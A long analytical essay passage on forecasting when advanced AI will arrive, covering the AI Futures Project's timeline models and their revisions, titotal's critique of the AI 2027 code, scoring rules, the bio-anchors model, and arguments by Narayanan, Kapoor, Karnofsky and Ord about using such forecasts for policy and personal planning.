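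This is fairly weak evidence. The group chose its examples with hindsight, neither date has come yet, and Moravec used the same approach to arrive at 2010. Moreover, Kokotajlo's best-known success is his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he says he wrote almost entirely from intuition. The essay described the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten wrote that a reader who missed the publication date could take it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history.

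### Letting events correct the numbers

Once a forecaster has published a number, events can show that it needs to change. In December 2025, for example, Kokotajlo said he would expect AI sooner if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it only doubled. He also thought benchmark progress would probably slow within a year or two.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than the two had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Readers of the December forecasts could see what had surprised the forecasters and how much difference it made.

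Recording and scoring every forecast makes it possible to judge a forecaster who keeps changing the date. The AI Futures Project has published a history of its authors' medians for artificial general intelligence. Kokotajlo's was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. These dates are so far apart that some will look bad whatever happens.

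A forecaster can reasonably change their mind often, but it is a warning sign if they can tell in advance which way the change will go. A forecaster who expects next month's evidence, on average, to raise a probability should raise it now. In December Kokotajlo mentioned private information that favoured an earlier date, and said he expected his next update to go in that direction. This could be consistent if he also saw a small chance of a large move the other way. Otherwise, his published distribution lagged behind his beliefs.

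A year of new data should also make a forecaster less uncertain on average, "or else we're messing something up", as the AI Futures Project told a reader. But uncertainty can grow in a particular year. If progress is slower than expected, probability moves to later decades, where it spreads over many more years.

### When judgement overrides the model

The group doesn't simply publish what comes out of the model. In December 2025 Lifland adjusted both the timeline and the takeoff:

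| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median date for AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Date by which AC has a 90% chance | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of going from AC to ASI within one year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of going from AC to ASI within three years | 43% | 60% |

He moved AC later mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. The previous model had given a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his instinct had been 2030. By December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller allowance this time because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly.

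His other main reason was training data. The model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, but it could be slower if AI-generated data turns out to be a poor substitute for real data. He expected a faster takeoff than the model did, mainly because the model leaves out hardware and economic automation. He also thought that companies with huge amounts of AI labour might switch to research that needs less computing power.

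Kokotajlo left his median where the model put it but widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9% chance that things would "go crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence would still not exist in 2050. His intuition was that AC was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model because he suspected his intuition was wrong.

Kokotajlo had also said he didn't trust the model very much, but he trusted the other methods even less. One was to extrapolate the revenue of leading AI companies. If that revenue, about $20 billion a year, kept growing 4.1-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion, around the size of the world economy, by about the end of 2031. Kokotajlo gave this method some weight, but nobody knows what level of revenue corresponds to artificial general intelligence, and fast-growing industries have always levelled off before.

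Lifland can move the date by a year and a half to allow for mistakes he can't identify, which raises the question of what the model contributed. The group says that modelling changed its members' beliefs, and its records partly support this. Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2035 to 2032 in late 2024, after early versions of a model gave earlier dates than he expected. It went back to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model, and to 2035 that November because of interim results from the new model. These shifts were at least as large as most of his adjustments.

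Kokotajlo's case is less clear. In February 2025 he moved his median from 2027 to 2028 and said the main reason was an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing for one of the models. He added that he probably found it convincing because recent events had already changed his intuitions.

It is harder to show that the adjustments make the forecasts better. Lifland thought his earlier adjustment had been good, but no event had confirmed this. The main change was that a newer model gave later dates. In November 2026 Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), that AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. If that happens, Lifland probably made the forecast worse by moving it from the old model's December 2028 to 2030. The move from late 2030 to mid-2032 would also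 have been in the wrong direction. Lifland believes that unknown mistakes tend to make a model's dates too early, but they could also make them too late, so they are a better reason to widen a distribution, as Kokotajlo did, than to move its median.

Judgement also enters through the inputs, where it may be harder for readers to spot. Forecasters who already favour 2028 might choose inputs that produce that date, even unintentionally. Lifland tried to guard against this when he decided how strongly superexponential the growth of time horizons should be. He first estimated how much harder it is to get from one horizon to another, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve, then fitted the curve to them.

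Kokotajlo did something similar in August 2026. He guessed the inputs for all three ways of estimating when AC will arrive, and the three methods gave nearly the same date. He took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the methods share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about computing power, so a mistake there would affect all of them. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs.

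### Scoring something that happens once

AC will arrive at most once, and a 60% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Checking calibration requires many forecasts. Forecasters who want feedback sooner can score predictions about intermediate steps.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the detailed scenario in *AI 2027* with events, estimates how fast reality is moving relative to the scenario, and stretches or shrinks the remaining schedule to match. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and has takeoff running from the start to the end of 2027, or from about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from about 32 to 49 months after publication (21 ÷ 0.65 and 32 ÷ 0.65), or from December 2027 to about May 2029. The group moved these dates later still because it expected growth in computing power and staff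 to slow.

The 65% depends on how the group combines its predictions. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The group had a reasonable argument for averaging by category, since it cares more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies have. But a different method would have moved the predicted start of takeoff by several months.

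A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. One of the simplest is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

The discussion that Patel hosted provides two forecasts to try it on. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If his number was 60%, they would score as follows:

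| Forecast | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kokotajlo, 60% | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 |
| Erdil, 20% | (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 | 0.2² = 0.04 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating what they really believe. If Erdil believes the probability is 20% and says so, his expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If he said 60% to sound more alarmed, it would be 0.32, and if he said 0% to sound more certain, it would be 0.20.

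One event is still weak evidence of who forecasts better, because even if 60% were exactly the right probability, Erdil would have a 40% chance of getting the better score. Asking separately whether the event happens by 2027, by 2028 and so on would test more of each forecaster's distribution. But a single surprise would affect all of those answers, so they wouldn't be independent tests.

The two men would also have to agree on what they were forecasting. Patel gave the deadline as the start of 2029, while Erdil spoke of the next three years, which would end in late 2029. Kokotajlo's forecast also applied only if AI companies didn't slow down substantially.

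Forecasts from AI companies can be even harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of Anthropic's statements seem to imply a probability above 50%, but the company's overall position is unclear. The public evidence needed to judge a forecast could also arrive late if companies don't release their most powerful AI quickly.

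Comparing forecasters on the same questions avoids some of these problems, because it shows who did better even when the questions were hard. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people answered questions about the year ahead. Their median forecasts were close on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, they expected a top score of 40%, and the best AI got 40.7%. They were much further off on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

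The survey also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who expected this by 2030 did about as well on the one-year questions as people who expected it later. This can happen because two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean. According to Epoch AI, this was a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median was then around 2031, and Erdil, who expected it to take decades.

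Good scores on benchmark questions therefore don't show whose AC date to believe. Scores on questions about automation itself are more informative. Kokotajlo's forecast about the automation of AI research in 2027 addresses one such question, and people should be able to start scoring it in about a year.

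## The case that the models are too weak to rely on

It may take years to learn which forecasters were right, and people have to make decisions in the meantime. Some critics argue that readers can judge the models sooner by looking at how the modellers got their dates. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, made the most detailed attempt, working through the roughly 300 lines of code behind the timelines model in *AI 2027*. At first titotal was content to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading.

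People in titotal's field generally want a model to have strong conceptual justification or empirical validation before they base decisions on it, and titotal thought this model had neither. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and at length in December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They thanked titotal for finding several mistakes but rejected the overall conclusion.

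The model predicted when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It used two methods. One extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached a threshold each forecaster chose. The other started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, and added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work.

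### A curve that reaches infinity

The first method started in April 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. In its superexponential version, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 45 months. If *t* is the number of months since the start, the horizon is:

15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

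The horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029, and for any later date the formula returns a complex number, which cannot be a length of time. If AI sped up research, the horizon would become infinite even sooner. Lifland gave this curve a 45% weight. The 10% figure was one of the most influential numbers in the model, but the original code used the same value in every simulation, and titotal found no explanation for the choice.

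The write-up did give some reasons for expecting superexponential growth in general. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this implies slower progress. Suppose a company releases two models 24 months apart, the first seven months after finishing it and the second only one month after. It finished them 30 months apart, so the improvement took six months longer than the gap between releases. Lifland and Kokotajlo dropped this argument. They also agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's data was weak evidence, because it could be a blip or a shift to faster but still exponential growth.

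That left two conceptual arguments. One is the argument from infinite horizons, which the original write-up didn't fully endorse but the December reply did.

The other argument is that later doublings of task length should be easier because they depend on skills that help with all long tasks at once. To get from one-minute to two-minute tasks, an AI mostly needs more specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task, whereas to get from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks, it mostly needs to be better at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. titotal doubted this. An amateur might manage a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of such work to learn from.

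The AI Futures Project now thinks it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. But neither argument implies this particular curve. The argument from infinite horizons only requires growth to outpace an exponential at some point, and the group accepts that this could happen late.

Lifland based his later estimates of how quickly doublings get easier on his own experience with coding projects. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. He settled on a median of 8% for the next model, partly because 30% fitted past data badly. The estimate is still mostly one person's intuition, though it is more careful than choosing 10% without explanation.

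### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

Since all the doublings together take 45 months, the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on its starting length. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and its median was 2035. titotal took this as a sign that something was wrong with the curve.

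Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the length of the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should have a much longer first doubling. It takes about 36 doublings to get from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes. For the doubling at 15 minutes to take 4.5 months, the one at 15 nanoseconds would have to take about 16 years, and AI would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

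This is a good answer to the nanosecond example. But the curve also makes the date insensitive to a number that forecasters actually disagree about. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about 1.5 months of work, while Lifland thought it needed 10 years. The second threshold is 80 times the first, yet the curve reaches it only about eight months later, after 37 months instead of 29. If the curve is wrong, a more cautious threshold does little to correct the date.

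### Running the model backwards

The model also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research. To test this assumption, titotal ran the model backwards and compared the result with what happened. The model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. The research multiplier even fell below 1 in the past, which would mean that researchers once worked more slowly than they would have without AI.

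Lifland and Kokotajlo traced this to a bug. The model started with a research multiplier of 1.1 and ended with 8.5 at the superhuman coder, and the code had to fill in the values between them. It took the geometric mean of the two multipliers for the halfway point:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to do this with the gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, and then add the 1 back:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

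In the published model, research therefore went about three times as fast at the halfway point, although Lifland had intended it to go less than twice as fast. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later.

It also made the superexponential curve fit past time horizons much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. The AI Futures Project admits that the good fit was largely luck, because nobody had tested it before publication. This supports titotal's complaint about the lack of validation, since a fairly simple check would have caught the bug, a nine-month error.

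The two sides disagree about how much weight these checks deserve. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider them useful but not decisive, because METR's series has few points and combines three different sets of tasks. The blogger thezvi went further in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thought the superexponential curves described a trend that was only about to begin, so there was little reason to expect them to match past data. That may be true, but then past data can't support the curves either. The AI Futures Project largely accepts this and relies on the conceptual arguments instead.

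### Differences between the write-up and the code

For the second method, the write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would match the best humans. The curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. But the code instead used each forecaster's own interval, which was September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

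The fitted curve was partly a guess, because the forecasters assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0. The best human scores 1.5, so if the ceiling were 1.4, AI would never match that. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fit suggested that AI had already nearly reached it.

titotal called the treatment of RE-Bench misleading, and at first also said that the write-up had left out the forecasters' own dates. That was wrong, and titotal apologised. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the explanation was unclear but denied misrepresenting anything, since the write-up listed their dates and said why they differed from the fit. They defended the use of judgement here, and it does seem reasonable to reject a ceiling that people have already exceeded. But they also agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point, and they later removed it.

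A graph on the *AI 2027* website caused a similar problem. It showed time horizons rising along a smooth curve that didn't come from the timelines model, and Alexander and Kokotajlo later cited new AI results that seemed to follow that curve. The caption said each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest AI systems, which would have made the fit look worse.

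Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised for the graph and later found that a bug had also distorted its curve. They pointed out that the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of their model. The new results would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines if compared with the real model, so the mistake hadn't exaggerated their case. That is a fair defence of their motives, but readers who used the graph to judge the model were still relying on the wrong curve.

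### Six curves through the same points

In the critique, titotal fitted two curves to the 11 data points METR's series had at the time. Each curve had three adjustable numbers, and the two fit almost equally well. But by 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points matter and what will happen next:

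| Story behind the curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the oldest data don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* superexponential, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster exponential of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth has been speeding up gradually all along | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
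| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal didn't endorse any of these curves or consider them equally likely. The point was that a modeller can get almost any date by choosing a story, and 11 data points can't show which story is right.

The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited the group's own blog. thezvi also agreed with it and thought that most forecasters were too certain. But Lifland and Kokotajlo conclude that forecasters should give each story a probability, while titotal doubts that anyone has good enough grounds to choose those probabilities.

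Even so, five of the six curves reach the lower threshold by 2031. As titotal noted, this is mostly because they share the assumption that current trends will continue. For a reader who accepts that assumption, and accepts time horizons as a good measure of progress, the curves are a reason to take early dates seriously, but much less of a reason to prefer 2027 to 2031.

titotal also objected to the number of inputs. The first method needed about nine, and the second added about five more, which is a lot for 11 data points. thezvi replied that the forecasters hadn't chosen most of these inputs to fit METR's data. If so, the usual worry about overfitting is less serious. But inputs that don't come from the data have to come from somewhere else, and forecasters may choose values that give the date they already expect. Lifland tried to avoid this, but he told a reader that he had probably done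 it to some extent, and that having so many free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast.

### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay people for finding errors and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's inputs, fixing all the problems they raised and a few the group found itself moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

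Lifland and Kokotajlo thought 30% was still high enough to support their main claim, that 2027 was a serious possibility. They also thought corrections this large were normal in a young field. For example, a forecaster at OpenAI had estimated that running transformative AI would take at least 100 million times as much computation as running GPT-4, which Kokotajlo thought was badly wrong. But if large errors are normal, readers should be wary of any new model that outsiders haven't checked.

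The main disagreement was about what people should do with such a model. titotal didn't mind rough models as an intellectual exercise, but objected to presenting them as rigorous research, attaching them to a dramatic story and promoting them on podcasts. titotal objected most of all to people basing life decisions on them, which titotal had seen happen. titotal advised people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and didn't offer a different forecast.

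The AI Futures Project replied that it had never claimed on its website that its predictions were as certain as physics. It had called its task impossible there and compared the scenario to a war game. But the timelines forecast had no such warning until the group added one saying that the forecast relied heavily on intuition.

Lifland applied his point about unstated probabilities to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Students who ignore AI because it is too speculative are in effect assuming that it won't change that career much. He added that extreme uncertainty could mean thinking human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, or giving some weight to AI researchers who expect it within a few years.

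This shows that a student needs some rough probability, but not that the model provides a better one. Suppose a student had planned to skip law school if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was above 40%. The student would have skipped it based on the published version of the first method, but gone based on the corrected version.

thezvi sided mostly with Lifland. He accepted several of the technical objections, including the ones about release dates and the backwards test, and agreed that the model understated its uncertainty. He dismissed others as nitpicks. In his view, modellers only have to justify choices that affect the result, and the exact ceiling on RE-Bench made little difference as long as it was above human level.

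He worried more about the thresholds than titotal did. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed greatly about the time horizon needed in the first method, but gave the same median of half a month for an important threshold in the second. He wanted to know how those views could be consistent. He would have preferred a simpler model, close to the first method, with more uncertainty about when and how strongly growth speeds up.

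thezvi's main objection was to the standard itself. No forecast that depends on human behaviour can be as accurate as physics, and people who reject the model will usually fall back on something worse. *The practical value of flawed models* likewise praised titotal's technical work but found its philosophical conclusions overconfident. thezvi accepted that being the least bad model isn't enough, because a model also has to be good enough to be useful. He thought this one was, but gave no test that would show it.

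### What the redesign fixed

The December 2025 AI Futures Model dealt with most of the objections specific to the old code. It dropped RE-Bench and replaced the faulty formula for AI's effect on research with a more detailed account of automation. The new account includes diminishing returns to software research, which the old model had handled badly. The simulations begin in 2012, so anyone can compare them with what actually happened, and the group used its estimates of past speed-ups when choosing the inputs. A website lets readers change the inputs and see the resulting curves.

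The forecasters can now vary how quickly doublings get easier, but they kept a superexponential curve because they hadn't found a better one that was equally simple. The forecast still depends heavily on this input, since METR's test of it moved the predicted date of AC by about two decades.

The redesign also made the model more complicated, and many of its inputs are still guesses. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters would otherwise have to account for the same factors in their heads. Asked about the new model, titotal said that its developers still needed to try to validate it against actual data.

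Kwa's simpler model gives a date in the early 2030s without using the curve that titotal criticized. But it also depends on guesses about how quickly automation rises and how much harder research becomes, and other guesses would fit the past about as well. Any model that extrapolates a short trend has this problem, because curves that fit the same past data can give different forecasts.

### An unknown amount of computing power

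An older objection goes to the threshold. In an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec in 1988, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available over time
- how quickly people learn about intelligence and algorithms
- how much computing power it takes to build such an AI at each level of knowledge

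Moravec could extrapolate the first of these from a graph. He predicted that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate of the human brain's computing power, by about 2010, and they did so in 2008. But human-level AI didn't arrive, because nobody knew how to build it with that much computing power.

Yudkowsky argues that the brain's computing power doesn't tell us how much a computer would need to match it. Engineers who knew enough could probably build a mind with less. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to work massively in parallel, while a chip can do billions of steps a second one after another. Engineers who know too little may fail even with far more computing power than the brain has. Yudkowsky was confident that human-level AI would come eventually but thought that almost nobody correctly predicts when an invention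 will arrive until it is about two years away, if then.

He applied the same objection to Cotra's 2020 model, which used several biological reference points. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it sooner, partly because he thought researchers would discover a completely different method before the current one succeeded.

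Six years later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looked at where the model had gone wrong. No completely different method had appeared, and progress had mostly followed computing power, as Cotra assumed. Her biggest error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency roughly tripled each year. With some smaller errors, this meant effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 50,000.

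Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, where the easiest improvements had already happened. When the analyst John Crox put updated growth figures into Davidson's version of the model, the date moved to 2030.

This history partly supports both sides. The largest error was in the growth of knowledge about algorithms, which Yudkowsky had said was hard to quantify. But researchers later measured it, and the better measurements moved the model's date close to what many forecasters now expect. Astral Codex Ten takes that as encouraging. However, agreement with other forecasts is weak evidence that the brain-based threshold was right, since nobody will know how much computing power was needed until someone builds the AI.

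The newer models have the same gap, but it is less serious. Forecasters still have to guess what time horizon, revenue or coding uplift would correspond to an AC, but these measures are much closer to what they want to predict than the number of operations in a brain is. An AI that makes programmers 20 times as productive is clearly getting close to replacing them, even if nobody knows exactly how close.

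### Whether a government can use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask what would justify letting a forecast influence the law. They consider three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. The first is to point to similar past events, as a car insurer does with accident records. The second is to use a reliable theory, as scientists do when estimating the risk from asteroids. The third is to offer a personal judgement and point to a good track record.

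They argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are unreliable because nothing similar has happened before, there is no reliable theory, and a record of forecasting ordinary events is weak evidence of skill at forecasting very rare ones. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a number below 1%. Telling them apart with the Brier score would take about a trillion forecasts.

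The problem with rare events mostly doesn't apply to timelines, because forecasters often put the probability of AC by a given year near 50%. The lack of a theory is still a problem, though. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the assumptions behind brain-based estimates as far more tenuous than those behind asteroid models, and the newer models' equations also depend on guesses.

Forecasters lack similar past events for only some of the questions. They have plenty of past benchmark scores and revenue figures to learn from, but no earlier case of AI replacing all of a company's programmers. Epoch AI's survey suggests that skill at forecasting benchmarks and revenue doesn't reveal who is right about unprecedented events.

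Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI milestones are easier to forecast than extinction, and that a good record on milestones is real evidence of skill. They mainly object that forecasters choose milestones that are easy to check but don't mean much. For example, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that number, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. AC avoids this problem, since it concerns real work inside a company, but it is harder to check because outsiders can't see whether a company would rather give up its programmers or its AI.

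Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their argument to public policy. They think forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so they would probably object less than titotal to a student using a model to choose a career. But a government has to justify restrictions to the people they burden. Lifland and his co-authors call for an industry-wide pause, which needs this kind of justification. A date that depends on the forecasters' intuitions is a poor justification, so they would need other reasons that people who don't share those intuitions can accept.

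But a government that ignores the forecasts is still relying on predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. Their claim about restrictions is also a prediction about something new, and it needs evidence too. Nor does uncertainty always favour waiting. The forecast from Cotra's model now looks about 20 years too late, so a government that dismissed it in 2020 and assumed little would happen before the 2050s would have been less prepared than one that took its 10% chance by 2031 seriously.

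## The case for using the models as aids to decision

A government could have taken Cotra's 10% chance by 2031 seriously without believing the rest of her forecast, as long as it accepted that AI might come early and that some preparation was worthwhile. Many people defend timeline models for this kind of use, but they disagree about how much a plan should depend on the probabilities. Some think a flawed model can be good enough to act on. Toby Ord wants planners to use the whole distribution, including dates that look unlikely. Others want to compare plans without first agreeing on probabilities.

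### Acting on a flawed model

titotal warned people against actions that would backfire if the *AI 2027* forecast turned out to be badly wrong. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay from 2025, replies that inaction can backfire too. People who refuse to act on the forecast often fall back on a rule of thumb, such as that it is usually best to stay in one's current job. That works well enough for someone who is merely bored at work. It may work badly during an enormous technological change, because people learned it in more normal times.

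The essay's author found the forecast very useful for thinking about timelines, despite disagreeing with its conclusions. The essay doesn't defend the details of the model. Its author had already experimented with the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to almost zero because the curve looked suspicious.

The essay then compares the harm from two mistakes. People who prepare for AI within a few years may look foolish, lose credibility or damage their careers if it comes later. But if everyone assumes that AI will come late and it comes early, nobody will be ready for mass unemployment or AI-assisted weapons. The essay considers it a fair hedge to save less for a few years, put off having children, or leave a computer science degree to work on AI safety. It describes such choices as reversible, but some couples who wait a few years to have children will find that they no longer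 can.

Like the minister's decision about safeguards, this argument needs only a rough probability, and people could arrive at one without a simulation.

The essay argues that the best career choice in AI governance depends on when artificial general intelligence arrives. Someone who expects it in a few years might go into state politics or work with the current administration. Someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise in a federal agency. Someone who splits their time between the two may end up with little influence now and little expertise later. Economists call this a corner solution, meaning that the best choice is at one extreme and a compromise does worse. Even rough evidence about which extreme is better can then change what someone should do.

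A bad model can also do the most harm in this situation. If people are choosing between two very different careers, an error in the probability may lead them to choose the wrong one, as would have happened to the student deciding about law school. The essay accepts that overreacting might be worse than underreacting in governance, and says this depends on payoffs it doesn't estimate. So it shows that a flawed model can matter a great deal to a decision, but not that the model will improve it.

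### Bounds instead of a date

A more modest way to use a model is only to rule out extreme views. Holden Karnofsky argued for using Cotra's model this way in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Cotra wrote her report. He agreed with most of the criticisms of the report. In the model, transformative AI results from an enormous amount of trial and error, and computing power is the only major obstacle. Karnofsky thought that AI would almost certainly not develop that way, and that other obstacles probably mattered too.

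He contrasted this with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and so produce a best guess. Cotra's model left out influences that were obviously important, so its median wasn't a best guess at the date. Karnofsky used it to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Range he could sympathise with |
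|---|---:|---:|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10 to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25 to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33 to 90% |

Karnofsky used the model to help him estimate the chance of transformative AI by 2060. According to the model, companies would by then be able to afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, using AI models ten times the size of a human brain. Researchers would also have had 40 years to work on the other obstacles. He therefore couldn't see why anyone would put the chance below 25%. But transformative AI didn't feel close when he was writing, so he thought more than 75% was too confident.

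These ranges reflect judgment as well as the model's output. As *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* points out, Cotra's conservative estimate gave a 2% chance by 2036, with a median of 2090, and her aggressive estimate gave 45%, with a median of 2040. Karnofsky's minimum of 10% was well above her conservative figure, partly because he thought the model understated the possible effects of growing investment in AI.

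Karnofsky's upper limit for 2036 now looks too low. Astral Codex Ten reports that most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Kokotajlo's early-2026 median for a similar milestone was 2030. But Karnofsky mainly wanted to know whether to take seriously the possibility that this is the most important century. A 10% chance was enough for that purpose, and the model's errors strengthened the conclusion. He couldn't have known this in advance, since he thought the missing influences could make AI arrive much later as well as much sooner.

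### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord wants planners to use the full probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. In his essay for Forethought, he defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

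Ord thinks everyone's distribution should have roughly this shape. Well-informed people from different fields give very different dates, and a forecaster with a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. He suggests that simply mixing the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil gave in 2023 would be a fairly good option.

Ord warns that ministers may respond to so much uncertainty by picking whichever plausible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ministers may also wait until the experts agree, but Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses will be possible.

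Ord thinks people should hedge by giving the early arrival of advanced AI more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far and started to bet on early arrival.

If transformative AI comes in 2035, the US will have held two more presidential elections by then. Today's leading AI companies may have collapsed with an investment bubble, and China may have built a strong chip industry in response to export controls. Ord therefore puts less value on plans that depend on today's politicians and companies. He would also avoid statements that will discredit people worried about AI if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

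If transformative AI arrives late, there is also time for slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five. Even if the book would be worthless once transformative AI arrived, it would keep 80% of its expected value, so it would only have to do 1.25 times as much good as a quicker project to be equally worthwhile.

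He adds that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick projects and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

The 80% is somewhat optimistic, because AI that arrives in the sixth year would leave the book only a year to have any influence. The figure also depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to different arrival dates. Someone who puts a 50% chance on transformative AI within five years should expect the book to lose half its value.

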